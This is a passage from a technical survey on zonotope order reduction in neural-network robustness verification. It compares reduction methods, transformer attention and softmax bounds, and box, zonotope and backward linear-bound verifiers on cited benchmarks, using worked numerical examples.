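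For a ball in n dimensions, the cube's score is approximately √(2n/(πe)), which is about 15 at n = 1,000. If the zonotopes in a wide network layer were as round as these random ones, rotating the box could not prevent a large loss, and keeping more generators would be the better use of memory.

### Sets with more structure

Zonotopes in a real calculation need not be round. Xie and Alanwar study systems whose equations are known only through noisy measurements. In a five-dimensional example, reduction along the standard axes gave a set of volume 1,438, and the same reduction after a fixed rotation gave 5.88. The fifth root of the ratio of the rotated volume to the standard one is 0.33. In the random experiments, PCA's best average was about 0.81 times the box's, in six dimensions at order 2. The five-dimensional case is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, so it shows that large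 gains are possible but not how common they are.

Xie and Alanwar also compared two quick rules for choosing the rotation with a numerical optimiser. The rules took 5 and 13 milliseconds and the optimiser took 113 seconds, but the resulting volumes differed by less than 1%. Optimisation had a clearer advantage in Kopetzki and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their solver could also skew the box, while Xie and Alanwar allow only rotations and reflections.

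Balakhnov, Savin and Klimchik (2023), in *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties*, found almost no difference between seven reduction methods, including Girard's and PCA, on a sequence of two-dimensional zonotopes from a controller for an inverted pendulum. Each method increased the volume by about 0.67% on average and by about 2% at most. They conclude that the error depended more on the geometry of the sets than on the method. Their controller works with zonotopes of order 6, so the reduced sets could keep most of their large generators, whereas Kopetzki and colleagues replaced them all.

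On average, PCA therefore did at least about as well as the axis-aligned hull in both comparisons that included the two, but its advantage ranged from nothing to a large factor. Its advantage on a neural network could fall anywhere in this range. Weight matrices that stretch some directions much more than others would favour rotation, while unstable neurons that add many axis-aligned generators would favour the standard box.

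### Volume and the margin

A classifier's proof depends on the width of the set in a few directions, one for each rival class, and the set with the smaller volume can be the wider one in those directions. Take the generators (2, 1) and (1, 2). PCA again chooses a rotation of 45°. For a direction w, the half-width of w·x is as follows:

| | Original | Axis-aligned hull | 45° hull |
|---|---|---|---|
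| Area | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Half-width for w = (1, −1) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Half-width for w = (2, 1) | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Half-width for w = (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The rotated hull has two thirds of the area of the axis-aligned hull. It is also exact for w = (1, −1), where the axis-aligned hull gives an interval three times as wide as the exact one. But if the margin has w = (2, 1) and equals 9.5 at the centre, the axis-aligned hull gives a lower bound of 0.5 and the rotated hull gives −0.5, so only the axis-aligned hull proves the property, despite its larger area.

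In high dimensions, the score R can also be nearly perfect when the reduced set is much too wide in one direction. Suppose a reduced set in 1,000 dimensions is ten times too wide in one direction and exact in all perpendicular directions. Its score is 10^(1/1000), or about 1.002. If the margin depends on the direction that is too wide, the proof may still fail.

The cube around a ball shows the same problem for a typical direction. In 1,000 dimensions its volume score is about 15, but in a random direction it is about 25 times as wide as the ball, which agrees with the √(2n/π) factor derived earlier for normally distributed weights. The volume score is lower because the cube touches the ball along the cube's own axes and extends far beyond it only towards the corners.

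The Hausdorff distance avoids part of this problem because it bounds the loss for every margin, but a large distance may come from a direction that no margin depends on. *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* uses this distance to limit zonotope reduction. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* also uses it, and calls the volume ratio problematic to compute in high dimensions.

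The volume ratio is undefined for some network layers. A zonotope with fewer generators than dimensions is flat and has zero volume, so the ratio would divide by zero. The earlier convolutional layer with 65,536 activations and 33,072 generators is an example. The zonotope for a layer of any size also has zero volume if the ReLU sets one neuron to 0 over the whole input region.

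## Certified radii of transformers under a generator limit

A transformer's attention layers multiply uncertain quantities by each other, which adds many generators to the zonotope. A generator limit keeps the computation feasible, but its effect on the certified radius is hard to separate from the effects of the rules used to approximate products and softmax.

### How attention multiplies noise symbols

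A transformer represents each word of a sentence by a vector, its embedding. An attention layer multiplies each word's vector by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of word i for word j is s_ij = q_i·k_j/√d, where d is the length of a query. The softmax function turns the scores of word i into positive weights that add up to 1:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

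The output for word i is Σ_j a_ij v_j, the weighted average of the values. Most transformers run several such computations, called heads, side by side in each layer.

The queries, keys and values are affine functions of the layer's input, so a zonotope represents them exactly, with shared noise symbols. Attention then multiplies queries by keys, divides exponentials by their sum and multiplies the attention weights by values. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that feed-forward networks never multiply or divide one perturbed quantity by another.

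If only one word is perturbed, the first layer is easier than the later ones. Only that word's query, key and value vary, so each head has one score in which both factors vary, and the other scores are constant or affine. As Huang and colleagues note, the layer's output then varies at every position, so from the second layer on, every score is a product of two varying vectors.

### Bounding a dot product

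Suppose a query and a key have the forms q = q₀ + Aε and k = k₀ + Bε. Their dot product is

q·k = q₀·k₀ + (Bᵀq₀ + Aᵀk₀)·ε + εᵀMε, where M = AᵀB.

As with the product of two numbers, the verifier replaces the quadratic part εᵀMε with an interval and one new noise symbol. It can compute that interval with a fast method or a more precise one.

The fast method applies the earlier product rule to each of the d coordinates and adds up the errors, so it misses any cancellation between coordinates. Take q = (2 + ε₁, 1 + ε₁) and k = (1 + ε₂, 3 − ε₂). The two products contain ε₁ε₂ and −ε₁ε₂, which cancel, so the dot product is exactly 5 + 4ε₁ + ε₂ and its range is [0, 10]. The fast method adds an error of 1 for each coordinate, which widens the range to [−2, 12].

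The more precise way computes M first. It can also use the fact that ε_i² lies in [0, 1], not [−1, 1]. The diagonal terms then shift the centre by Σ_i M_ii/2, and the new generator has size

½ Σ_i |M_ii| + Σ_{i<j} |M_ij + M_ji|.

Squares such as ε² arise because queries and keys come from the same input. For example, with ε in [−1, 1], the true range of (2 + ε)(2 + ε) is [1, 9]. The precise rule gives [0, 9], and the faster one gives [−1, 9].

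The precise rule takes much more computation. With d = 64 and 20,000 generators, the affine part of one score takes about 2.6 million multiplications, while M takes about 26 billion. The work for M grows with the square of the number of generators, so keeping a tenth of them reduces it by a factor of 100. Reducing the zonotope may therefore make the precise rule feasible where it otherwise would not be. Reduction loses correlations, but the precise rule recovers some precision, so the certified radius could grow or shrink.

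### Softmax

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(s_ij) gives

a_ij = 1 / Σ_k exp(s_ik − s_ij).

The differences between scores are exact in a zonotope, and any shift common to all the scores cancels. Only the exponential and the reciprocal then need to be enclosed.

The narrowest parallelogram around the exponential can contain negative values, although the exponential is always positive. On the range [−3, 3], its lower edge falls to about −10.7. The computed range of the softmax denominator may then include 0, where the reciprocal is undefined. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives this as the reason not to build softmax from exponentials and reciprocals.

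A flatter slope avoids the problem but loses some precision. If the lower edge touches the curve at a point t, its value at the left end l is e^t(1 + l − t), which is positive whenever t < l + 1. On [−3, 3], meeting this condition widens the error band from about 10.8 to at least 19.3.

The Chebyshev method removes the division instead. For three scores, let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the two competing scores and the one of interest. The weight is then σ(−L), where σ is the sigmoid function and

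L = d₁ + log(1 + exp(d₂ − d₁)).

Both functions are defined everywhere and have slopes between 0 and 1. The method uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also store products of noise symbols. The weights keep their shared symbols, so the method can bound the difference between two weights directly, whereas separate intervals would ignore that one weight tends to fall when another rises. The paper states that the literature had no sound softmax rule for sets, but *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) had already presented one in DeepT, a zonotope verifier.

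### Where to place a generator limit

The networks that Huang and colleagues tested have four heads, vectors of length 256 and feed-forward layers with 512 neurons per word. For a 20-word sentence in which every word varies, a verifier that uses the rules above would add up to this many generators in one transformer layer:

| Step | New generators |
|---|---|
| Scores | 4 × 20² = 1,600 |
| Softmax weights | 4 × 20² = 1,600 |
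| Weighted averages of the values | 20 × 256 = 5,120 |
| ReLU neurons, if all are unstable | 20 × 512 = 10,240 |
| Total | 18,560 |

The layer's output has 5,120 coordinates, so the order rises by up to 3.6. For a 100-word sentence, the layer adds up to 156,800 generators and the order rises by up to 6.1, because the number of attention scores and weights grows with the square of the sentence length.

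The reduction rule of Mirman and colleagues could limit this growth by keeping k generators and adding the others to a box. But the verifier has to turn the box back into ordinary generators before the next attention layer, so for the 20-word sentence it would start that layer with up to k + 5,120 generators. Choosing k well below 5,120 would therefore save little more and would discard more correlations.

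The residual connection, which adds a layer's input to the output of its attention step, affects where the verifier should reduce. Suppose one coordinate of the input is ε₁ and the attention step returns −0.5ε₁. Their sum is 0.5ε₁, with range [−0.5, 0.5]. If the verifier reduces only the attention output, it replaces −0.5ε₁ with 0.5η, where η is a fresh symbol, and the range of the sum becomes [−1.5, 1.5]. Both choices are sound, but if the verifier instead reduces the input before the two paths separate, both paths contain the same η and the terms still cancel.

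### DeepT and the multi-norm zonotope

Tests of transformers often perturb an embedding within a ball in the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, or the ℓ2 norm, which limits their Euclidean length. An ordinary zonotope cannot represent a high-dimensional ball of either kind exactly. DeepT extends it to the multi-norm zonotope, which can be written as

{ c + Aφ + Bε : ‖φ‖_p ≤ 1, every entry of ε lies in [−1, 1] }.

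The symbols in φ share one limit on their ℓp norm, while those in ε vary independently. The half-width in a direction w is ‖Aᵀw‖_q + ‖Bᵀw‖₁, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For example, if w·x depends on two symbols with coefficients 3 and 4, its half-width is 7 when the symbols are independent and 5 when they share an ℓ2 limit.

How much this matters can be estimated from radii that Huang and colleagues measured with a verifier based on linear bounds. They trained small transformers to classify the sentiment of sentences from two datasets, Yelp and SST, and perturbed one word at a time. The average certified radii were:

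| Dataset, layers | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 radius ÷ ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 1.156 | 0.307 | 0.0262 | 11.7 |
| Yelp, 2 | 1.081 | 0.211 | 0.0164 | 12.9 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.653 | 0.130 | 0.0103 | 12.6 |
| SST, 1 | 2.859 | 0.466 | 0.0346 | 13.5 |
| SST, 2 | 2.056 | 0.329 | 0.0244 | 13.5 |
| SST, 3 | 1.505 | 0.271 | 0.0204 | 13.3 |

A verifier that first encloses the ℓ2 ball in a box can certify an ℓ2 radius only as large as its ℓ∞ radius. In these networks, that would make the ℓ2 radius about 12 to 13 times smaller. The √(2n/π) formula from the section on precision predicts a factor of 12.8 for 256 dimensions and a random direction. Enclosing the ℓ1 ball in a box would make the ℓ1 radius 44 to 84 times smaller.

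The shared limit also restricts order reduction. Moving a symbol from φ to ε is sound but loses precision, because the symbol is no longer bound by the shared limit. Moving a symbol from ε to φ is unsound, because two independent symbols can both equal 1, while a shared ℓ2 limit would keep their Euclidean length to at most 1, so the new set would leave out reachable points. The input has only 256 norm-limited symbols for each perturbed word, so replacing them would save few columns.

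Bonaert and colleagues report average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the previous best verifier. They also certify long sentences in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Ten words with three options each give 59,049 possible sentences. DeepT encloses all the combinations at once, and Bonaert and colleagues estimate that checking them individually would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

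### What the factor of 28 measures

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the first transformer verifier in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. It bounds each quantity between two linear functions of the input, so it has no growing list of generators to reduce. A backward computation starts from the quantity to be bounded and substitutes the linear bounds of earlier layers one after another. In the attention layers, the verifier instead carries the bounds forward from the input towards the output to save computation.

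Such a forward process resembles a zonotope with a strict generator limit. If the upper and lower functions have the same slopes, they describe a zonotope that keeps the input's noise symbols and puts every later error into a box. The next affine layer then widens the box as if those errors were independent. DeepT can give such errors their own symbols, which may later cancel. Its advantage over a forward verifier could therefore come partly from keeping more generators.

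The factor of 28 comes from comparing whole verifiers, which also differ in their rules for products and softmax, so it does not isolate the effect of order reduction. Measuring that effect would require varying the number of generators while keeping the network, inputs and other rules fixed.

Huang and colleagues write that DeepT verifies no more than the backward version of the method of Shi and colleagues, but is considerably more efficient. This is compatible with the factor of 28 if that factor is measured against the faster forward version. In that case, DeepT's main achievement would be to approach the precision of backward bounds with less computation.

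The way a verifier bounds softmax can by itself make a large difference to certified radii. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the whole softmax with linear functions instead of splitting it into simpler operations. On Yelp and SST, its certified radii are up to 3.24 times those of CROWN-BaF, a verifier that combines backward and forward steps, with similar running times. GaLileo uses no generators, so a zonotope verifier's large gain over a linear-bound baseline is not by itself evidence that the generators are responsible.

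### Tighter linear bounds

Most of the recent transformer verifiers described here avoid generators in the same way. For the product xy with x in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], Shi and colleagues use the lower bound

l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

In the earlier product example, x was in [1, 3] and y was in [2, 4], and the zonotope's lower bound was 0. The linear lower bound 2x + y − 2 has a minimum of 2 over these ranges, which is the true minimum of the product.

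The zonotope rule is not worse on average. If m_x and m_y are the midpoints of the two ranges and r_x and r_y their half-widths, the cheap rule encloses xy between the planes

m_y x + m_x y − m_x m_y ± r_x r_y.

Huang and colleagues show that these planes, those of Shi and colleagues, and a family in between all have the same average distance, r_x r_y, from xy, the smallest possible for any plane. They differ in where they are close to xy. A linear-bound verifier can choose the upper and lower planes separately, but in a zonotope they must be parallel, and the midpoint planes are the only parallel pair in the family.

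Their method adjusts the planes by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the margin. On the networks in the table above, this increased the average certified radii by 0.3% to 10% over the fixed planes of Shi and colleagues. The gain was smallest for the one-layer SST network. Verifying one input at one radius took up to 100 seconds on three-layer networks, compared with up to 21 seconds for the fixed planes.

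According to the paper's introduction, the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot verify. The experiments show only that it certifies a larger radius than the baseline in about 85% of cases, which is a weaker result. That share is approximate because one table entry counts 54 wins among 50 instances.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also uses the planes of Shi and colleagues for dot products. It splits softmax into an exponential, a reciprocal and a product, and writes all the bounds in terms of the input, so it has no generators to reduce either.

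*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves the softmax step exactly when the verifier has only an interval for each score. Suppose a head averages the values 1, 2 and 5, and each score lies in [−1, 1]. Each weight then lies between about 0.063 and 0.787. Using the lowest weight for every value gives a lower bound of 0.51, although any weighted average of these values is at least 1.

Raising a score lowers the average if its value is below the current average and raises the average if its value is above. The average is therefore smallest when the scores of the smallest values are at their upper ends and the others are at their lower ends. The verifier only has to sort the values and try each cut-off. In the example, the best choice puts only the first score at its upper end, and the true minimum is 1.53.

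The method improved certified rates on attention models trained on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that score intervals alone cannot give a tighter bound, so any further improvement needs information about correlations among the scores or between scores and values. A zonotope records both kinds of correlation through its shared noise symbols, but taking the interval hull of the scores and values would discard these correlations.

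*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents ARC-Tran, which certifies decoder-only transformers. Earlier methods for transformers mainly covered changes that preserve sentence length, such as replacing words, but ARC-Tran also covers changes that shift the positions of later words.

### Recent zonotope methods

Winninger (2025) makes the zonotope more expressive instead of smaller. His hybrid constrained zonotopes combine the linear equations of the constrained zonotopes described earlier with noise symbols that can only be −1 or 1. Computing a neuron's range then requires solving an optimisation problem, which becomes the main bottleneck. His method uses the dual problem, which assigns a multiplier to each equation. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so stopping the solver early loses some precision but preserves soundness.

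*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to testing a fixed number of generators. It extends findings about a network's internal workings from a single input to all inputs in a small region. Its test network is a synthetic four-layer transformer with vectors of length 8. At a perturbation size of 0.005, the verifier carried a zonotope from layer to layer and certified 12.5% of the queries at the second layer and none at the third. At 0.01, it certified none at either layer.

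The alternative approximates the preceding layers by a linear function around the original input and keeps a limited number of directions, so the number of generators entering an attention layer depends on that limit and not on the depth. This version succeeded in every multi-layer setting where the sequential one had failed, and took about 45 seconds per perturbation size instead of 1,040. The sequential method was therefore no more precise, despite keeping more generators. But the two versions also approximate the layers differently, so the experiment does not measure the effect of the limit alone, and a network this small provides little evidence about the transformers in practical use.

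## Comparisons of boxes and zonotopes on feed-forward networks

Boxes and unreduced zonotopes are the two extremes of order reduction. Comparing them on a trained network shows roughly how much precision order reduction could lose and how much time it could save.

### From AI2 to DeepZ

Gagandeep Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ in 2018 on the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On their largest network, with 88,500 hidden neurons, DeepZ verified 97% at a perturbation size of 0.1 and took 133 seconds on average. They also compared it with AI2 and Fast-Lin on a network with 610 hidden neurons, at perturbation sizes from 0.005 to 0.03, and concluded from their experiments that DeepZ was faster and more precise than earlier verifiers.

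DeepZ and AI2 both use zonotopes and differ mainly in their ReLU rules. Comparing them shows that the choice of rule matters even with the same representation, but it provides little evidence of what a verifier gains by using zonotopes instead of boxes.

### Boxes, zonotopes and backward bounds on 32 networks

A newer comparison comes from Avaljot Singh and colleagues, who used their compiler Neuton to run several verifiers on the same 32 networks at the same perturbation sizes. One computes with boxes, one is DeepZ, and one is DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron by linear expressions and substitutes them backwards through the network. The table gives the running time for one batch of images on seven of the networks:

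| Network | Training | Perturbation size | Images | Boxes | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 50 neurons | Standard | 0.004 | 100 | 0.04 s | 0.16 s | 0.45 s |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 neurons | Standard | 0.004 | 100 | 0.31 s | 10.5 s | 17.0 s |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | DiffAI | 0.1 | 100 | 0.07 s | 1.48 s | 2.91 s |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | DiffAI | 0.14 | 10 | 0.27 s | 115 s | 71.0 s |
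| CIFAR-10, 6 × 500 neurons | Standard | 0.00004 | 100 | 0.27 s | 29.3 s | 47.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMed | Standard | 0.00004 | 100 | 0.21 s | 25.7 s | 22.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.002 | 10 | 0.13 s | 53.4 s | 52.3 s |

Over all 32 networks, the geometric mean running time is 0.13 seconds for boxes, 4.70 for DeepZ and 7.58 for DeepPoly. DeepZ takes about 4 times as long as boxes on the smallest network and over 400 times as long on ConvSuper. Order reduction can therefore save little time on small networks but a great deal on large convolutional ones.

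The 2018 experiments also included a network called ConvSuper, with 88,500 hidden neurons, on which DeepZ took 133 seconds per image. DeepZ now takes about 12 seconds per image on a network of the same name. The hardware and perturbation sizes differ, so the speedup is only approximate, but better software has clearly made unreduced zonotopes faster to compute.

The average precision score was 23% for boxes and 74% for DeepPoly. These scores cover networks with very different perturbation sizes, so they are not certified accuracies at one common size. Singh and colleagues show DeepZ's scores only in charts, but their results for another verifier, PolyZono, suggest an upper limit. PolyZono computes both a zonotope and DeepPoly's linear bounds, and uses the tighter range for each neuron. It scored exactly the same as DeepPoly, so adding the zonotope did not improve the result. DeepZ alone is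 therefore unlikely to score above 74% on average. If so, reducing all the way to boxes would lower the average score on these networks by at most 51 percentage points.

### Switching to boxes partway through

ZID, one of the new verifiers, comes close to an experiment on order reduction. It carries a zonotope through the early layers, switches to boxes for the middle layers, and uses DeepPoly's backward substitution for the last layer. The switch to boxes takes the interval hull of all the generators at once.

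ZID's average precision score was 51%. It was more precise than boxes on 22 of the 32 networks and faster than DeepZ on 28. In a separate test with ten images per batch, ZID took 2.21 seconds on ConvSuper, compared with 117 for DeepZ, and 1.55 seconds on the CIFAR-10 ConvBig network, compared with 52.9. ZID was slower than DeepZ on the smallest network, at 0.21 seconds compared with 0.07, because the final backward pass takes longer there than the whole zonotope computation.

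The 51% reflects both the hull and ZID's last step, which substitutes linear bounds all the way back to the input and so recovers some of the correlations that the hull discarded. The hull still affects those bounds, because their slopes depend on the neuron ranges, and the middle layers' ranges come from boxes.

A fairer baseline is CROWN-IBP, which uses boxes for all hidden layers and then a similar backward pass. Singh and colleagues describe both CROWN-IBP and plain boxes as far less precise than the other verifiers on most networks. ZID's advantage over CROWN-IBP comes from using a zonotope in the early layers, where there are few generators. A verifier with limited compute could also keep correlations in the early layers, where tracking them takes the least computation. Tighter early ranges also leave fewer unstable neurons in later layers.

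### Limiting generators in other ways

Current zonotope tools such as CORA, a toolbox for reachability analysis, and PyRAT can also limit the number of generators. A verifier can also slow the growth by choosing transformers that add fewer noise symbols. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, study networks that round each activation to an integer and then clamp it to a fixed range. They enclose the combined operation between two parallel lines, which adds one noise symbol per neuron instead of the two needed to treat rounding and clamping separately, and gives tighter bounds.

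Reduction is harder for polynomial zonotopes, whose generators can have products and powers of noise symbols as coefficients. These sets can follow a curved activation function more closely than ordinary zonotopes can, but squaring each coordinate of a polynomial zonotope with h such generators produces h + h² of them before the verifier merges duplicates, or about a million for h = 1,000. The usual order reduction first encloses the set in an ordinary zonotope, which treats every product of symbols as an independent symbol.

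Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications in Formal Neural Network*, give an example with two symbols α₁ and α₂ in [−1, 1]:

x = 2 + α₁α₂⁴ − α₁α₂²

y = 2 + 2α₁α₂⁴ + 3α₁α₂²

The ordinary enclosure replaces α₁α₂⁴ and α₁α₂² with two independent symbols. This gives x the range [0, 4], but its true range is [1.75, 2.25] because the two terms nearly cancel.

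Exponent relaxation instead replaces α₂⁴ with α₂² and bounds the difference. On [−1, 1], the two powers differ by at most 1/4, so the method adds a quarter of the first generator, (0.25, 0.5), with a new symbol. Both original terms now contain α₁α₂², so their generators sum to (0, 5). The resulting set has the exact range of x. Enclosing it in an ordinary zonotope gives an area of 5, compared with 20 for the direct enclosure.

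The relaxed set still has two generators. Relaxation helps when the verifier later simplifies the set, because fewer terms then depend on one another. It widens the range of y from [−3, 7] to [−3.5, 7.5], so a proof that needs y > −3.2 succeeds with the direct enclosure but fails with the relaxed one. As with the rotated boxes, a smaller area does not guarantee a better margin.

The error from relaxing an exponent shrinks as the exponents grow. Replacing α³ with α gives an error of up to 0.385, while replacing α⁷ with α⁵ gives at most 0.123. Ladner and Althoff therefore let the user set a threshold below which exponents are not relaxed. To decide which generators to merge, they build a graph that links generators with similar exponents and greedily choose the link with the smallest error. This takes O((h + q)hn + h²p) time for h polynomial generators, q ordinary ones, p symbols and n dimensions.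 The h² term makes the method slow on the sets that most need reduction, those with very many generators.

### Splitting the input region

A verifier can also use its computing time to analyze smaller input regions. In a smaller region, fewer neurons are unstable, so the zonotope gains fewer generators and the ReLU approximation is more precise.

Splitting works best with few inputs. If all n inputs contribute equally to the half-width of a bound, halving one input's range reduces the half-width by a fraction 1/(2n). This is 10% for the five inputs of the ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance networks, but only 0.06% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

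In the earlier ten-layer calculation, keeping the zonotope at constant size made propagation 5.5 times faster, so the verifier could analyse five subproblems in the time it would otherwise spend on one. With 784 inputs, five subproblems could not make up for a large loss of precision from the interval hull. With five inputs they might, but propagating the unreduced zonotope is then usually fast enough that reduction is unnecessary. Combining reduction with input splitting thus looks most useful for networks with few inputs and very wide or deep hidden layers.

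The direction of the split matters too. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y in [0, 1]:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x)

The output never exceeds 1, but boxes give an upper bound of 2 and a zonotope gives 1.5. Suppose a verifier keeps halving the range of x and analyses the piece nearest x = 1. After n halvings, the zonotope upper bound on that piece is (2ⁿ + 2)/(2ⁿ + 1). This is about 1.001 after ten halvings and never reaches 1, because the line x = y still passes through the piece and the second neuron remains unstable.

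A single cut along x = y is enough to compute the output range exactly. Where y ≥ x, the second ReLU passes its input through, so the output is y. Where y ≤ x, it returns 0, so the output is x. Both cases give the range [0, 1], and neither adds a generator.

Neither half is a box, so Hjort and Rezine rotate the coordinates to make one axis perpendicular to the cut, and enclose each half in a rectangle in the new coordinates. The rectangle has twice the area of the triangular half, so the upper bound in the first pass is still 1.5. But this pass establishes that the second neuron is stable. Using this fact, the verifier repeats the analysis in the original coordinates and gets an upper bound of 1.

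On ACAS Xu, their method needed up to 100 times fewer splits than ReluVal, a verifier that splits one input at a time. This does not reduce the running time proportionally, because each of the method's splits requires solving linear programs. These programs involve only the network's inputs, so they are small when there are few inputs. In deeper networks, a split can also produce three subproblems instead of two, because the verifier has only linear bounds on a neuron's value, and these may not determine whether the value is above or below 0.

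### Backward linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN have no growing generator matrix, because they store each neuron's linear bounds in terms of the previous layer and substitute backwards only when computing a bound.

In the two-input network from the start, the margin is ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 0.5, where z1 lies in [1, 5] and z2 in [−2, 2]. The first ReLU equals z1, and the second is at most z2/2 + 1. Substituting gives

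margin ≥ z1 − z2/2 − 0.5 = 2.5 + 0.5x1 + 1.5x2,

which is at least 0.5 for inputs in [−1, 1]. This equals the zonotope's bound, because the upper line for the second ReLU is the same as the top edge of the zonotope's parallelogram. The lower line can differ, since DeepPoly chooses it separately and a zonotope needs two parallel edges.

In the running times above, DeepPoly's backward substitution was faster than DeepZ on only five of the 32 networks, all convolutional. Some of the difference comes from the software, since the hand-optimised library auto_LiRPA ran DeepPoly in a geometric mean of 4.40 seconds, slightly less than Neuton took for DeepZ. Backward substitution can also use a lot of memory because it creates large temporary matrices. DeepPoly in Neuton used 21.3 GB for ten images on the CIFAR-10 ConvBig network.

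Stopping substitution early in a backward verifier resembles order reduction. A verifier that stops after p layers and uses the neuron ranges at that point treats the neurons there as independent, which saves time but discards correlations from earlier layers. Singh and colleagues varied p on all 32 networks. On some, precision was already highest at p = 0, and on others it improved until the substitution reached the input. Stopping at the right layer reduced the running time by a factor of up to 139 without lowering the precision score.

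Another verifier saves expressions from earlier substitutions and reuses them in later layers. It was faster than DeepPoly on 24 networks, but its average precision score was 53%, compared with DeepPoly's 74%. Reuse fixes each neuron's bounds without accounting for how later layers will combine them, so some errors that could have cancelled no longer do. The forward linear bounds for transformers have the same weakness.

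Backward bounds also combine well with splitting. α,β-CROWN, which uses both, won the 2024 neural network verification competition. Koller and colleagues showed on benchmarks from that competition that zonotopes can still be competitive when combined with splitting.

### Adding constraints to the zonotope

Constrained zonotopes approximate ReLU more tightly but require more computation. The version used by Debbas and colleagues, like PyRAT's, adds two linear inequalities on the noise symbols for each unstable neuron. These inequalities exclude the points of DeepZ's parallelogram where the output is below 0 or below the neuron's input. Computing the range of an output then requires linear programming instead of a sum of absolute values.

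In the two-input network, the inequalities raise the lower bound of the second hidden neuron from −1 to its true value of 0. But the lower bound on the margin stays at 0.5, because the margin is smallest on the top edge of the parallelogram and the inequalities only remove points near the bottom edge. The effect of the constraints, like that of the interval hull, therefore depends on the direction of the margin.

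Debbas and colleagues measured the trade-off on ten ACAS Xu networks. They bounded the difference between the outputs of each network and of a version that stores its numbers in 6, 8 or 10 bits. They compared plain and constrained zonotopes with symbolic differential reachability analysis (DRA), which uses linear bounds to track the difference itself through the layers. Narrower intervals are better:

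| Input radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | Symbolic DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 (1 ms) | 1.4 (94 ms) | 8.5 (422 ms) |
| 6/256 | 7.7 (1 ms) | 4.7 (170 ms) | 14.9 (485 ms) |
| 13/256 | 175.0 (3 ms) | 111.9 (413 ms) | 74.0 (611 ms) |
| 19/256 | 512.2 (1 ms) | 326.5 (541 ms) | 194.4 (641 ms) |
| 26/256 | 1,108.4 (3 ms) | 705.6 (691 ms) | 435.0 (660 ms) |

The constraints narrowed the intervals by 36% to 39% at every radius, but took about 200 times as long on average. Halving the input region would often be a better use of that time. Doubling the smallest radius makes the plain zonotope's interval more than three times as wide, and going from 6/256 to 13/256 makes it 23 times as wide. A verifier could analyse more than a hundred smaller regions with plain zonotopes in the time it takes to solve the linear programs once. With hundreds of inputs, splitting would help much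 less and constraints would be more attractive.

In one case, the experiment also found that correlations made almost no difference. The original network and its rounded version receive the same input, so the two zonotopes could share their input symbols. Sharing them changed the average width only from 361.11 to 361.18. One reason may be that the shared version needs an extra rounding approximation at the input. The average also depends mostly on the largest radii, where errors from later layers probably dominate.

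A verifier that reduces a constrained zonotope must also handle the inequalities that contain the removed symbols. It can drop them, which is sound because removing a constraint can only enlarge the set, or it can replace them with weaker ones. To weaken Σ_j a_j ε_j + b ≥ 0, the verifier deletes the removed symbols from the sum and adds the absolute values of their coefficients to b. Every point that satisfied the old inequality also satisfies the new one, but the new one excludes fewer points.

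*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) uses zonotopes inside an optimisation method. Earlier methods of this type divide the network into small problems but treat each neuron independently, ignoring correlations between them. Jordan and colleagues divide a deep network into many two-layer problems and describe their intermediate values with zonotopes. Solving even one of these problems exactly is provably hard, so they solve relaxed versions. They report tighter bounds in less time than linear programming and earlier methods of this type, so the extra information in a zonotope can be worth the extra computation even when the verifier also optimises.

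### How training changes the cost of a hull

Whether boxes are precise enough depends partly on how the network was trained. Interval-bound training propagates a box through the network for each training example and computes the loss from the worst scores inside the output box. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to improve those scores. Propagating the box takes about twice as many multiplications as an ordinary forward pass.

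Training with boxes shrinks the quantities that make an interval hull imprecise. Suppose two neurons both depend on the same noise symbol with coefficient 1, and the next layer gives them weights of 10 and −10. In a zonotope, their contributions cancel and add nothing to the half-width, while in a box they add 20. A loss computed from the zonotope would leave these weights unchanged, but a loss computed from the box would push them towards 0, so an interval hull would have less cancellation to destroy.

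The perturbation sizes in the 32-network benchmark suggest the same. For the MNIST network ConvSmall, the benchmark uses 0.004 after standard training, 0.005 after training on perturbed images found by an attack (PGD), and 0.1 after DiffAI training, which computes its loss from boxes or hybrid zonotopes. For the CIFAR-10 version, the sizes are 0.00004, 0.0005 and 0.004. Singh and colleagues selected these sizes for testing, so they are not certified radii. But they probably reflect the range in which verifiers give informative results, which would be 25 to 100 times larger for the DiffAI networks than for those with standard training.

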